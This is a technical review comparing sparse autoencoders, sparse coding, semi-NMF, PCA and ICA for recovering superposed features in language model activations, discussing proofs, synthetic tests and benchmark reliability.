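Shafran, Geiger and Geva (2025), in *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups*, applied semi-NMF to MLP neurons in Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 2B and GPT-2 Small. They also limited how many neurons each direction could use. After each update, they kept only the largest 1% of a direction's entries by absolute value (5% in GPT-2) and set the rest to zero. Llama has 14,336 neurons in each MLP layer, so this leaves about 143 per direction.

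The algorithm alternates between fitting the directions with the coefficients fixed and updating the coefficients with the directions fixed. It fits the directions by least squares, which has a direct solution because the directions can now be negative. It updates the coefficients by a multiplicative rule similar to Lee and Seung's, modified to handle negative numbers. The limit on neurons rules out many of the replacements described above, because z₂ − z₁ usually involves more neurons than either direction alone. Unlike sparse coding, this limit does not directly restrict how many features are active on an input.

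They used ranks of 100, 200, 300 and 400. The main experiments used only 200 sentences, which GPT-4o-mini wrote to illustrate 20 concepts. The directions they found in Llama include one for the word "resonate", one for implementing or establishing something, and one for historical documents.

Shafran and colleagues tested whether each direction detects a concept. They had GPT-4o-mini describe the direction from the inputs with the largest coefficients, then write five sentences that fit the description and five neutral ones. They measured the cosine similarity between the direction and each token's activation vector, took the highest value in each sentence, and compared the averages for the two sets. More than 75% of the directions scored higher on the matching sentences. The results were generally comparable to or better than those for two public collections of sparse autoencoders (SAEs),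 Llama Scope and Gemma Scope, and better than those for SAEs with 100 hidden units that Shafran and colleagues trained on the same 200 sentences.

Higher ranks usually improved the detection scores, but in layer 12 of Gemma they made them worse. Shafran and colleagues suggest that the rank k may have exceeded the number of meaningful concepts at that layer. Because the data was built around 20 concepts, it is hard to tell whether such a limit comes from the layer or from the sentences.

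They also tested steering, which means adding a direction to the model's activations to change what it writes. They gave the model the opening "I think that", added each direction or its negative at seven strengths, and generated eight continuations per setting, or 112 per direction. GPT-4o-mini rated how well the continuations expressed the concept and how fluent they were. In a check on 50 examples, its ratings had a correlation of 0.8 with human ratings. Each direction's score was its best result across the settings. Semi-NMF did better than the SAEs at every layer tested. It often matched or exceeded difference-in-means, a supervised method that subtracts the average activation on neutral sentences from the average on sentences about the concept.

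These results show that semi-NMF can find useful directions from very little data, but they are weaker evidence that it is better than SAEs in general. Shafran and colleagues trained 252 small SAEs to find good settings, but they report that the small dataset made training unstable and that many hidden units never became active. The public SAEs had much more training data, but they were trained on the MLP's output rather than on its neurons, and the comparison used 100 of their features chosen at random. Some of those features may be rare or hard to describe, while semi-NMF fits its directions to common patterns in 200 sentences written to illustrate clear concepts.

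The experiments provide less evidence about superposition. Even the largest rank, 400, is far below the number of neurons in a layer, which is 3,072 in GPT-2 Small, 9,216 in Gemma and 14,336 in Llama. A layer could contain 100 directions that are easy to describe and useful for steering whether it has fewer features than neurons or many times more. Shafran and colleagues acknowledge that they did not benchmark ranks of 500 or more, and they leave thousands of features to future work. As with the neuron groups for a single image, a low rank is reasonable for a narrow dataset, but the resulting directions describe that dataset and not the whole layer.

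The study by Shafran and colleagues helps explain why feature directions overlap. The directions for the seven days of the week shared a core set of neurons, and each day also had neurons of its own. When the researchers amplified the shared neurons in GPT-2 Large, the scores (logits) for all seven days rose by 4.7 to 6.0. Amplifying the neurons specific to Sunday raised the score for "Sunday" by 2.6 and lowered the scores for the other days by 0.4 to 2.0. The separation was imperfect, since amplifying Thursday's neurons also slightly raised the score for "Wednesday".

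So a neuron can respond to several features because the features are related, not only because the layer has too few neurons to give each feature its own. The interventions support the division into shared and specific neurons, but they don't settle what counts as a feature. Seven overlapping day directions would produce the same activations as one "day of the week" direction plus seven directions for what is specific to each day. The first description uses fewer directions but more neurons per direction. Which one semi-NMF finds depends on the rank and the limit on neurons per direction.

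Shafran and colleagues explored this dependence by repeatedly applying semi-NMF to the directions it had already found, using a smaller rank each time. Specific directions, such as those for individual days, merged into broader ones, first for parts of the week and then for days in general. They see this as the reverse of feature splitting, where one feature in a small SAE corresponds to several in a larger one, and suggest that splitting may reflect how the model builds features rather than a fault in SAEs. In a broader test on Llama, 46% of the tokens that the specific directions promoted most were also among those promoted by the broader direction they merged into, compared with 5% for unrelated directions.

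Barez and colleagues, whose survey shares two authors with the semi-NMF study, conclude that semi-NMF is competitive with SAEs in small-scale evaluations but that systematic comparisons at large scale remain limited. They also note that scaling NMF to large dictionaries takes a lot of compute. Once k exceeds d, reconstruction error alone no longer helps select meaningful directions, and without large-scale comparisons it isn't known whether limiting the number of neurons per direction still would.

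## What an overcomplete dictionary adds, and what else it needs

A dictionary with more directions than dimensions can include every feature direction, which no basis can do under superposition. But each activation vector can then be written in infinitely many ways. The pentagon's five directions sum to zero, so adding the same amount to all five coefficients leaves x unchanged. If only feature 1 is active, at full strength, the coefficients are (1, 0, 0, 0, 0), but (1.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2) gives the same x. Both sets are non-negative, so requiring non-negative coefficients doesn't rule out the second. An overcomplete method therefore also needs a rule for choosing among the possible sets of coefficients.

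### The sparse coding rule

Sparse coding prefers the explanation with the fewest active features, but trying every combination is hopeless in a large layer, since there are about 10⁵⁷ ways to choose 20 active features from 6,144. Many algorithms instead minimize

½‖x − Wf‖² + λ(|f₁| + |f₂| + … + |fₙ|)

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second, the L1 penalty, is λ times the sum of the coefficients' absolute values. This sum is only a stand-in for the number of active features, but it makes the problem convex when the directions are fixed, so any local minimum is also a global minimum.

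The sparsest code for x is not always unique. Suppose two different codes, f and g, each have at most k active features and produce the same x. Then W(f − g) = 0, and f − g has at most 2k non-zero entries, so some set of 2k directions is linearly dependent. If every set of 2k directions is linearly independent, this can't happen, so a code with k active features is the unique sparsest code for x.

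Any two of the pentagon's directions are independent, so the condition holds for k = 1 and sparse coding can identify a single active feature. The condition fails for k = 2 because four directions in a plane cannot be independent. For example, features 1 and 3, both at strength 1, add up to (0.19, 0.59), which is also what feature 2 produces at strength 0.62. Feature 2 alone is sparser and has a smaller penalty, so sparse coding returns feature 2 even when features 1 and 3 are the active ones. When each feature has a 0.1 probability of being active, about 20% of the non-zero inputs have two or more active features.

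Some of these inputs are still recoverable if coefficients can't be negative. When features 1 and 2 are both at strength 1, features 1 and 3 could produce the same point, but only at strengths of 2.62 and 1.62, so the correct pair has the lower L1 penalty. All five neighbouring pairs can be recovered this way, but the five non-neighbouring pairs are decoded incorrectly. With known directions and a very small λ, non-negative sparse coding recovers the coefficients on about 89% of the pentagon's non-zero inputs.

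The cross fails the independence condition even for k = 1 because its opposed directions lie on the same line, so a positive coefficient on one can produce the same activation as a negative coefficient on the other. Ruling out negative coefficients removes this ambiguity.

In a layer with 768 dimensions and directions in general position, the condition allows up to 384 active features. This is too optimistic in practice, because independent directions can be so close to dependent that a little noise makes two codes indistinguishable. Barin-Pacela and colleagues use a stronger condition, the restricted isometry property, which requires W to approximately preserve the length of every vector with at most 2k non-zero entries. Random directions satisfy it with high probability once d is on the order of k log(n/k), the figure given earlier for nonlinear methods.

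Low overlap also guarantees independence, but this condition is much more conservative. Any 2k directions are independent if 2k − 1 times the largest overlap is below 1. A largest overlap of 0.2, typical of 6,144 random directions in 768 dimensions, guarantees uniqueness only for up to two active features.

### Learning the directions

The L1 penalty can also help find the feature directions when they are unknown because, as with non-negative matrices, an activation vector has the smallest penalty when one dictionary direction points straight along it. Suppose a dictionary for the pentagon has its first direction tilted 10 degrees from w₁ towards w₂. An input with only feature 1 at full strength now needs 0.96 of the tilted direction and 0.18 of w₅, so its penalty rises from 1 to 1.14. Inputs with several active features barely offset this rise, because the tilt increases the penalty for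 about as many of them as it decreases. The penalty therefore favours the five feature directions, even though the covariance and kurtosis are the same in every direction.

Dictionary learning alternates between two steps until the directions settle. It first finds a sparse code for every input while keeping the directions fixed. It then keeps the codes fixed and adjusts the directions to reduce the reconstruction error, without letting their lengths grow. Optimizing the codes and directions together isn't a convex problem, so the result can depend on the starting point.

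A common way to find the codes is to start with f = 0 and repeat the update

f ← max(0, f + ηWᵀ(x − Wf) − ηλ)

where η is a step size. Each update reads the part of x that the current code doesn't yet explain, adds those readings to the code and subtracts a small threshold. FISTA, the algorithm that Barin-Pacela and colleagues use, is an accelerated version.

In the pentagon with feature 1 at full strength, η = 0.4 and λ = 0.1, the first update gives feature 1 a coefficient of 0.36 and its two neighbours 0.08 each, because both overlap with w₁. As feature 1 explains more of x, less remains for the neighbours to explain, and after ten updates their coefficients are zero. Feature 1 settles at 0.9 instead of 1 because the penalty shrinks every active coefficient.

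The data must also be varied enough. If two features always appear together in the same proportion, no method can separate their directions. Barin-Pacela and colleagues cite classical results showing that the dictionary can be identified, up to order and scale, when the codes are sparse and include enough different combinations of active features.

### Replacing the search with one step

A sparse autoencoder replaces the repeated updates with a fixed formula:

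f̂ = ReLU(R(x − b) + c)

x̂ = Ŵf̂ + b

The encoder applies a linear readout R, adds a bias c to each hidden unit (latent), and sets negative results to zero. The decoder multiplies the results by Ŵ, whose columns are the learned directions. Training adjusts R, Ŵ and the biases together to minimize the reconstruction error plus an L1 penalty. The encoder has the same form as the first update above, which starts from f = 0, so it is a linear map followed by a threshold and a ReLU.

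Stopping after one step makes the readings less accurate. In the pentagon, a bias of −0.31 removes the false reading from a neighbouring feature at full strength, but also reduces every true reading by 0.31, so features weaker than 0.31 disappear. Later SAEs change the activation function to reduce this error. JumpReLU keeps readings above a threshold at their full size, and Top-K keeps the k largest readings and sets the rest to zero. With k = 1, Top-K decodes every pentagon input with one active feature. With k = 2, it picks the correct pair when features 1 and 2 are both at strength 1, but reads each at 1.31, because one step can't correct for their overlap.

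Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic tried several classical dictionary learning methods before choosing SAEs, which they describe as a weak form of dictionary learning. They wanted a method that could scale to billions of activation vectors. They also worried that iterative methods might be "too strong" and recover features that the model itself can't access. Finding the sparsest code exactly is NP-hard, and the network is certainly not doing that. An SAE resembles the network's own MLP layers, so the features it recovers should be closer to those the next layer can use.

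In *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders*, O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2024) consider this too restrictive, because a transformer's activations result from many rounds of attention and MLP computation. The concern also applies more to coefficients than to directions. A researcher could learn the directions with a powerful search, then check separately which features a simple readout can detect.

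In 2022, Sharkey, Braun and Millidge at Conjecture ran the first encouraging test of SAEs on superposition. They generated 256-dimensional activations from 512 random feature directions, with about five features active at a time and some active more often than others. They then trained SAEs on these activations and used cosine similarity to compare each true direction with the closest learned one. The SAEs recovered nearly all the directions, but only when the weight of the L1 penalty was within a roughly tenfold range. Below that range, the SAEs reconstructed the activations well but learned the wrong directions.

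### Why one step cannot recover every code

O'Neill and colleagues proved that an SAE encoder can't recover every sparse code under superposition, even when a search could recover them. The difference between the encoder's codes and the best available ones is called the amortisation gap, because the encoder applies one mapping learned from the training data instead of solving for each input's code separately.

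The proof extends the earlier rank argument. Before the ReLU, the readings are RWf. When feature i is active, its reading must equal its strength whether or not feature j is also active, so feature j can't change reading i. If every pair of features can be active together, all interference must be zero and RW must be the identity matrix, which is impossible when n > d. The ReLU can't correct the readings of active features, though it can set false readings of inactive ones to zero.

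This rules out recovering every code exactly, but it doesn't rule out recovering typical codes well. O'Neill and colleagues acknowledge earlier proofs that simple encoders can succeed with high probability on random codes if training starts close to the correct dictionary.

They also measured the gap on synthetic data with 16 features in eight dimensions, three of them active at a time. Their score matches each latent with a different true feature and averages the correlations, so a perfect score is 1. When trained on the true codes, an encoder with an extra hidden layer of 1,024 units scored about 0.1 higher than the SAE encoder. When the methods had to learn both directions and codes, sparse coding scored more than 10% higher than the others on the codes, and about 10% higher than the SAE on the directions. The gap between the two encoders was slightly larger with 1,000 features in 200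 dimensions. The true coefficients came from a normal distribution, so they could be negative. A ReLU can't output negative values, which may explain part of the SAE's disadvantage.

### Shrinking and vanishing features

*On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways an SAE can misrepresent features that are active together. It analyses an SAE that has no L1 penalty or biases and whose encoder uses the true feature directions, so any shrinking of feature activations comes from interference.

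In their first example, one feature has a dimension to itself and two others point in opposite directions along a second dimension. The true strengths are 0.5, 1.0 and 0.8. The opposed features nearly cancel, and the SAE's activations are 0.5, 0.2 and 0, so the strongest feature appears weaker than the first and the third is missing. In the second example, three features point 120 degrees apart in a plane, with strengths of 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3. The SAE's activations are 0.3, 0 and 0, so it misses the second and third features.

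A better encoder would fix little of this. In the first example, sparse coding also returns 0.5, 0.2 and 0, because that is the sparsest non-negative explanation of the activation vector. In the second, it returns 0.4, 0.2 and 0, so it detects the second feature, which the SAE misses. Both methods miss the third feature because equal amounts of the three features cancel, as in the earlier colour example. Both examples have too many active features for the sparsest explanation to be the true one.

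Cui and colleagues propose giving less weight to the reconstruction error on neurons that mix many features. They use each neuron's variance as a rough guide to this mixing, so it doesn't have to be known in advance. On synthetic data with many active features, the reweighting brought the codes closer to the true ones, but it can't restore a feature whose contribution has cancelled out.

### When recovery is provable

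Cui and colleagues' positive results are for extreme sparsity, where almost every non-zero input has exactly one active feature. They prove that in this setting an encoder using the true directions recovers the features if no two directions have a positive overlap.

This condition excludes most superposition, because at most 2d directions in d dimensions can all have zero or negative overlaps with each other. Opposed pairs reach that limit. The theorem therefore covers the cross but not the pentagon, where neighbouring directions overlap by 0.31. The paper's own test had 200 features in 20 dimensions, where at most 40 directions can meet the condition, so the condition failed unless the toy network that supplied the directions left out most of the features. The SAEs' latents still became more specific as the features became rarer, which suggests that sparsity helps beyond the cases the theorem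 covers.

Cui and colleagues also state that, under these conditions, the true dictionary is the only optimal one when the SAE has one latent per feature. The cross appears to be a counterexample when the SAE uses a plain ReLU and no penalty. Four latents aligned with the positive and negative directions of any two perpendicular axes reconstruct every point in the plane exactly, so every rotation of the cross has zero error. With an L1 penalty, the true axes would have the lowest loss.

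Tang, Saini and colleagues (2025), in *On the Theoretical Foundation of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability*, allow positive overlaps up to some size ε. They show that an encoder and decoder made from the true directions have a squared error proportional to ε², but their proof also contains a factor that grows with the number of features. For example, with 6,144 random directions in 768 dimensions and no biases, a single active feature produces small positive readings on about half of the other latents, which together make the reconstruction about five times too long. Negative biases would remove most of these readings, and Bricken and colleagues found biases important in toy models. O'Neill and colleagues found that biases made no significant difference to their SAEs, but they tested only 16 features.

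Tang and colleagues also prove that, under extreme sparsity, the error is close to its minimum if and only if the SAE perfectly reconstructs each feature when that feature is active alone. The rotated cross satisfies this condition without recovering any feature.

Training can also stop at a poor solution. Suppose there are two features and two latents, and a Top-1 rule keeps only the larger reading. If the first latent has the larger reading for both features, the second never activates, and reconstruction is best when the first latent's decoder direction lies between the two features. A small change to the encoder doesn't change which latent has the larger reading, so gradient descent can't escape this solution. Tang and colleagues prove that such local minima exist for many groupings of features. Their result helps explain why Bricken and colleagues got better dictionaries by periodically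 resetting inactive latents to match activation vectors that the SAE reconstructed badly.

### Testing directions and encoders separately

A poor code can come from a poor encoder or from poor directions. Barin-Pacela and colleagues tested these two causes separately on synthetic data with ten active features, using FISTA to find the codes. With the true directions, FISTA scored at least 0.95 on the same kind of correlation measure for dictionaries of 50 to 10,000 features. The activations therefore contained enough information to recover the codes.

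With 100 features in 47 dimensions, FISTA combined with dictionary learning scored about 0.5 after training on 100 inputs and 0.98 after training on 1,000. ReLU and Top-K SAEs levelled off between 0.35 and 0.45, even with 100,000 inputs. JumpReLU SAEs got worse with more data and ended below 0.1.

Next, Barin-Pacela and colleagues kept the SAEs' learned directions and replaced only the encoder with FISTA. This hardly improved the codes for most SAEs, so they conclude that the main problem is the directions, not the encoder. Top-K with 100 features was an exception. Its directions had an average cosine similarity of 0.93 with the true ones, and FISTA scored 0.87 with them, but only about half of the latents that its own encoder activated were correct. Here the encoder was the weaker part, as the theorem on the amortisation gap would suggest.

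The poor results for the other SAEs may be partly due to their training. The ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs activated about 90% of their latents on each input, so their codes were not sparse. Their L1 penalty had a weight of 0.0001, which was probably too small. Barin-Pacela and colleagues varied the penalty in FISTA, but only after the directions had been learned, and this can't correct directions that an SAE learned with too weak a sparsity penalty.

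These experiments also tested unfamiliar combinations of features. During training, feature 1 never appeared with any feature from the second half of the list, and in the test it appeared only with those. A classifier then predicted whether feature 1 was stronger than 0.5. For dictionaries of up to 500 features, it was right 92% of the time using codes from dictionary learning and 83% of the time using the activations directly. The SAEs' codes gave no consistent advantage over the activations. Dictionary learning searches for each new input's code separately, so it depends less on which features appeared together during training.

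Dictionary learning also failed on the largest problems, where its score fell to about 0.3 with 10,000 features. But these tests used only 5,000 training inputs with ten active features each, so each feature was active about five times on average, compared with about 500 times when there were 100 features. The decline may therefore be due as much to a shortage of data as to the difficulty of learning a large dictionary.

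### Good reconstruction with the wrong features

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin et al., 2026) argues that earlier synthetic tests were too easy because they typically had only about twice as many features as dimensions. Its own test used 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, with 20 features active on average, and gave each SAE the correct number of latents and the correct average number of active latents.

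When all the features were equally frequent, three of the four types of SAE explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the feature directions. One of the three was BatchTopK, which applies the Top-K rule to a whole batch of inputs at once. It matched only 3 of the 3,200 directions with a cosine similarity above 0.8. The fourth type, Top-K, recovered 99.9% of them. Korznikov and colleagues attribute the difference to Top-K's strict limit on how many latents can be active for each input, which leaves less room for alternative solutions.

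In a second version, some features were active on 6% of inputs and others on only three in a million. All four SAEs explained about 71% of the variance. Top-K recovered 43% of the features and the others between 7% and 9%, nearly all of them among the most frequent. The most frequent 9% of features accounted for about 59% of all activations, so an SAE could reconstruct the data fairly well without the rest. PCA misses rare features for a similar reason, but an SAE has enough directions to represent them.

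Recovering the coefficients is much harder in some synthetic tests than in others. Barin-Pacela and colleagues found that FISTA, given the true directions, begins to succeed when the number of dimensions reaches about 2k ln(n/k). The table applies this rough threshold to each test.

| Test | Features, n | Active, k | Dimensions, d | Threshold, 2k ln(n/k) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharkey, Braun and Millidge | 512 | 5 | 256 | 46 |
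| O'Neill and colleagues, small | 16 | 3 | 8 | 10 |
| O'Neill and colleagues, large | 1,000 | 20 | 200 | 156 |
| Barin-Pacela and colleagues | 100 | 10 | 47 | 46 |
| Korznikov and colleagues | 3,200 | 20 | 100 | 203 |

The 2022 test had more than five times as many dimensions as the threshold, which helps explain why a simple SAE did so well. The test by Korznikov and colleagues had only half the threshold number, so even FISTA given the true directions would probably have made many errors in the coefficients. Top-K still found nearly all the directions when the features were equally frequent. An algorithm can apparently recover the dictionary even when it can't recover the coefficients accurately, because it can combine evidence about a direction from many inputs, while each code depends on a single activation vector.

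By the same threshold, a layer with 768 dimensions and 6,144 features would need only about 229 dimensions when 20 features are active. But this assumes random directions and independent features, which real layers may not have.

### Which assumptions do the work

Sparsity matters more than the number of directions. Without a sparsity constraint, an SAE with 2d latents can reconstruct any activation vector perfectly by using one latent for the positive part of each neuron's output and another for the negative part. Its latents are then just the neurons. NMF has the same problem once its rank reaches d. PCA ignores sparsity, while ICA benefits from it but still returns at most d directions. Overcomplete ICA can identify more directions from statistical independence, but independence alone doesn't recover the coefficients.

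Low overlap mainly helps with the coefficients. It means fewer feature combinations produce similar activations, and it makes a single encoding step more accurate.

The amount of data needed depends on the rarest feature of interest. A feature active on three inputs in a million appears only about three times in a dataset of that size, but about 3,000 times in a billion inputs. More data would not help PCA find the pentagon's directions.

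The right dictionary size is harder to specify. If there are fewer latents than features, some features have no direction of their own. Sharkey, Braun and Millidge found that dictionaries up to eight times too large still contained nearly all the true directions, although larger dictionaries needed a stronger L1 penalty. But their measure considered only the best match for each true feature, so it ignored the surplus latents. If two perpendicular features are both active at strength 1, representing them separately has an L1 penalty of 2, while using a single direction halfway between them has a penalty of 1.41. An SAE can therefore lower its penalty by using a spare latent to represent a frequent combination, and a researcher could mistake that latent for a separate feature.

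## Comparing the methods on language models

Unlike in synthetic tests, researchers have no list of a language model's true features to check a dictionary against, so they rely on indirect measures. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* separates four claims that such measures might support: that a method recovers the underlying features, that people can interpret its directions, that the model uses them, and that they are useful for some task. Most comparisons of SAEs with PCA and ICA provide evidence about interpretability and usefulness, but only indirect evidence about recovery.

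### How researchers score directions

To compute an automated explanation score, a language model reads passages on which a direction has large readings and writes a short description, such as "legal terms and court case references". A model given only the description then predicts the readings on other passages, and the score measures how well the predictions match the actual readings. A high score shows that the direction tracks a describable property, at least on those passages. But a direction tilted away from a feature can have nearly the same top passages as the feature, so the score is a weak test of whether the direction matches the feature exactly.

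In human labelling, a person writes the description and can test it on sentences written for that purpose. This is slow, so samples are small. Neither kind of explanation can reveal a feature that no direction in the dictionary matches.

Sparse probing starts from a property instead of a direction. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) selects the k latents whose average activations differ most between texts with and without the property, and trains a linear classifier on only those latents. If a single latent is enough, some direction tracks the property closely. This is closer to a test of recovery, but it covers only properties that someone has labelled. The 35 tasks in *SAEBench* come from five datasets and test for properties such as language, profession and sentiment. A latent that mixes two features can also pass if the test texts contain only one of them.

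Intervention tests change activations along a few directions and measure the effect. In targeted probe perturbation (TPP), a researcher trains a linear classifier, or probe, for each of several classes, finds the latents most closely tied to one class and sets them to zero. The score is high if this lowers the accuracy of that class's probe much more than that of the others. TPP measures effects on probes, not on the model's output. Another test, RAVEL, edits latents to make the model place Paris in Japan, for example, then checks that the model still gives French as the language spoken in Paris.

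A successful edit shows that a direction can influence the model's output, but the model may not normally use that direction. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* describes an experiment in which the edited direction combined a part that tracked the concept but had no effect on the output with a part that affected the output but was normally inactive. Editing along this direction changed the model's answer by activating the second part.

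### The 2023 comparison

In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) made the comparison that established SAEs as the better method. They worked mainly with the residual stream of Pythia-70M, a language model with six layers and 512 dimensions. For each layer, they trained an SAE with 1,024 latents, twice the number of dimensions. They then computed automated explanation scores for 150 SAE features and for 150 directions from each of four alternatives: PCA, ICA, the neuron axes and random directions. GPT-4 wrote each description from five passages, and GPT-3.5 used it to predict the activations on ten more, five with high activations and five chosen at random.

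In the early layers, the SAE features scored far higher than all four alternatives. This advantage shrank with depth, and by layer 4 the SAE was about level with ICA. In the final layer it was barely ahead. ICA was the best of the alternatives, and the neuron axes did no better than random directions. Even the SAE's scores, which are correlations, were modest. Its first five features in layer 1 scored 0.33, −0.11, 0.55, 0.57 and 0.19.

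SAE latents have one advantage unrelated to their directions. Each has a negative bias, so it is active only when its reading is fairly large, whereas a principal component has a non-zero reading on almost every input. Cunningham and colleagues therefore repeated the test with versions of PCA and ICA that kept only the K largest readings on each input, where K was the average number of active latents in an SAE. This narrowed the gap between these methods and the SAE only slightly.

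They suggest that ICA beat the other alternatives because interference from many features is roughly Gaussian, which makes a genuine feature stand out by its heavy tails. The same effect made ICA look good in the example with 6,144 features. Their data support this only weakly, since they report the correlation between kurtosis and explanation score as 0.24 in one place and 0.15 in another.

The comparison of SAEs with PCA is more reliable than the comparison with ICA. For PCA, the researchers used the leading components, which probably helped it. In their preliminary tests on an MLP layer, roughly the first 30 of 2,048 components were easy to interpret, and the rest were no easier to interpret than individual neurons. ICA was at a disadvantage because their software for it was slow, so they fitted it on about 4 million activation vectors, while the SAEs had between 5 and 50 million.

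In the same study, SAEs with fewer latents than the layer has dimensions had explanation scores about as high as the larger ones. An overcomplete dictionary was evidently not necessary for interpretable directions, so the SAE's lead over PCA must have come mostly from the sparsity penalty and the encoder. The larger dictionaries did reconstruct the activations more accurately, so they described more of the layer with features of similar quality. They still left a lot out. Replacing the activations in layer 2 with the SAE's reconstruction raised the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, from 25 to 40.

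Many features from SAEs trained on the MLP neurons were more interpretable than the neurons, but many latents never became active. In a dictionary with twice as many latents as neurons, sometimes fewer than half the latents were active enough to score, so the usable part was no longer overcomplete.

Cunningham and colleagues also compared SAEs with PCA by intervening on layer 11 of the larger Pythia-410M. The model completed sentences in which Alice gives something to Bob. The researchers also ran it on a version with a different name in place of Bob, copied the values of selected features from that run into the original one, and measured how closely the model's predictions then matched those for the altered sentence. Reaching a given match took fewer changes and smaller edits with SAE features than with principal components. An autoencoder trained without a sparsity penalty did not have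 this advantage, which again suggests that sparsity is the cause. PCA was better in one respect, since copying all its components reproduces the altered activations exactly, while an SAE's reconstruction error limits how close it can get. The researchers did not test ICA this way.

### SAEs on untrained models

Explanation scores can be high even when a model has learned nothing. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of those models with random weights. For some copies, they redrew every weight matrix from a Gaussian with the same mean and variance as the trained one. For others, they kept the trained token embeddings and redrew the rest. As a control, they replaced the trained model's token embeddings with random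 vectors, drawn anew each time a token appeared.

They scored 100 latents from each SAE. On the largest model, the explanation scores for trained and random weights overlapped, while the control stayed near chance. Reconstruction accuracy was often similar too. The gap was clearer in the smaller models, and Bricken and colleagues had earlier found that explanation scores distinguished a trained one-layer model from a random one.

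In the trained models, latents in later layers responded to a wider variety of tokens, as one would expect of more abstract features, while in the random models they mostly still responded to only one token or a few. A latent that responds only to the word "after" is easy to describe, so it scores well whether or not the model was trained.

The SAEs on random models may have recovered real features. A random Pythia model still gives each of its roughly 50,000 tokens its own embedding in at most a few thousand dimensions, and only one token is present at each position. Its input therefore already consists of sparse features in superposition. Heap and colleagues suggest that random layers may preserve or even strengthen this structure, and they found some support for both in toy models. Their result means that a high average explanation score cannot distinguish features the model learned from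 features already in its input. They do not argue that SAEs miss what trained models learn.

In a complementary control, Korznikov and colleagues used a trained language model but kept parts of the SAE fixed at random values. These partly random SAEs matched fully trained ones on explanation scores, sparse probing and causal editing. Among tens of thousands of directions, some will correlate with a given property by chance, and a trainable encoder or decoder can compensate for much of the randomness in the other.

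### The reliability of the benchmarks

Karvonen and colleagues trained more than 200 SAEs for *SAEBench*, mostly to compare SAE designs. They also included a PCA baseline, fitted on 200 million activation vectors, with each principal component treated as a latent. PCA reconstructs the activations perfectly, so it beats every SAE in the collection on that criterion, but nearly all its latents are active on every input.

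In their results, reconstruction and explanation scores generally improved as the dictionaries grew from about 4,000 to 65,000 latents, but a problem called feature absorption got worse. Suppose one latent responds to words beginning with S and another to a particular word that begins with S. Both should be active on that word, but using only the specific one is sparser. The general latent then fails to activate on an arbitrary few per cent of the words it should detect. An overcomplete dictionary can thus have enough latents to represent a feature and still represent it wrongly, because the sparsity penalty favours using fewer latents at once. Only Matryoshka SAEs, which learn nested dictionaries of several sizes at once, largely avoided the increase in absorption.

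Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, checked whether the scores in *SAEBench* measure anything stable. The first check was to run each test five times on the same SAE, changing only the random seed. For sparse probing with one latent, the scores of two SAEs tested once each would have to differ by 0.035 for the difference to be reliable. A newer version of the test, with 113 datasets instead of five, lowered this threshold to 0.004. For TPP with 50 latents removed, the threshold was 0.083, close to the average score of 0.094.

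He then scored SAEs at intervals during training. Scores on TPP with 500 latents removed, and on a related test called spurious correlation removal (SCR), got worse as training went on, which would imply that an untrained SAE is better than a trained one. In SCR, a researcher trains a probe on biased data, such as biographies in which every doctor is a man, and measures how much of the bias disappears after removing the latents linked to gender.

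The third check used synthetic activations with 16,384 known features. Chanin trained 35 SAEs with 4,096 latents each and assumed they would learn roughly the 4,096 most frequent features. He measured dictionary recovery by matching each latent with a different true direction and averaging the cosine similarities. The table shows how strongly each benchmark score correlated with this measure across SAEs.

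| Benchmark score | Fewest latents | Intermediate | Most latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing (1, 4 or 16 latents) | +0.70 | +0.76 | +0.49 |
| TPP (10, 100 or 500 removed) | −0.03 | +0.46 | +0.60 |
| TPP on features too rare for the SAE to learn | +0.42 | +0.75 | +0.71 |
| SCR (10, 100 or 500 removed) | +0.65 | −0.15 | −0.64 |

TPP with ten latents removed was unrelated to recovery. It tracked recovery better on features that the SAEs had no room for, where it should have shown no relationship. SCR with ten latents removed appears to do reasonably well in the table, but it scored a perfect dictionary of 4,096 true features below 11 of the 35 trained SAEs.

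Sparse probing came out best, but its scores saturate. With 16 latents, accuracy on single features was above 0.99 for almost every trained SAE, while their average similarity to the true directions varied from 0.56 to 0.79. Two dictionaries can therefore have nearly equal probing scores even if one is much closer to the true directions. This check could not include explanation scores or RAVEL, because synthetic features have no meaning to describe in words.

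### ICA with better convergence

In June 2026, Liu and Han argued that unreliable fitting had made ICA look worse than it is. They applied ICA to every layer of GPT-2 Small, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen 3.5 2B Base. They used a million activation vectors per layer and a GPU implementation of FastICA, and changed the usual procedure in three ways.

The first was to divide each activation vector by its length, so that a few very large activations could not dominate the fit. Apart from any constant offset, this does not change the feature directions, because it divides all of an input's coefficients by the same number. It makes the coefficients somewhat dependent on each other, because a feature's coefficient now shrinks when other features lengthen the vector.

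The second change relaxed the stopping rule. Standard FastICA accepts a fit only when every component has stopped changing. Liu and Han also accepted a layer if 95% of its components had stopped, and marked the rest as unstable. Finally, if a layer still failed, they halved the number of components and tried again. In standard FastICA, reducing the number of components discards low-variance directions, which can lose rare features.

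With the standard procedure, FastICA converged on only 2 of GPT-2's 12 layers. Dividing each vector by its length raised this to 8, and the more lenient stopping rule raised it to 10, so most of the gain came from better fitting and the rest from a lower standard. The standard procedure's poor convergence also casts doubt on the 2023 ICA baseline, which used ordinary FastICA software. Liu and Han needed only a million vectors per layer, so poor convergence may have hurt that baseline more than the shortage of data did.

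They then randomly selected 50 converged components from each model and had experts label the side of each component with the strongest readings. The experts labeled 127 of the 150 components with high confidence, 8 with medium confidence and 7 with low confidence. The other 8 remained unclear. Results were similar across the three models. More than half of the components responded mainly to a particular word or short phrase, but others responded to something broader, such as scientific citations or the repetition of an earlier section heading.

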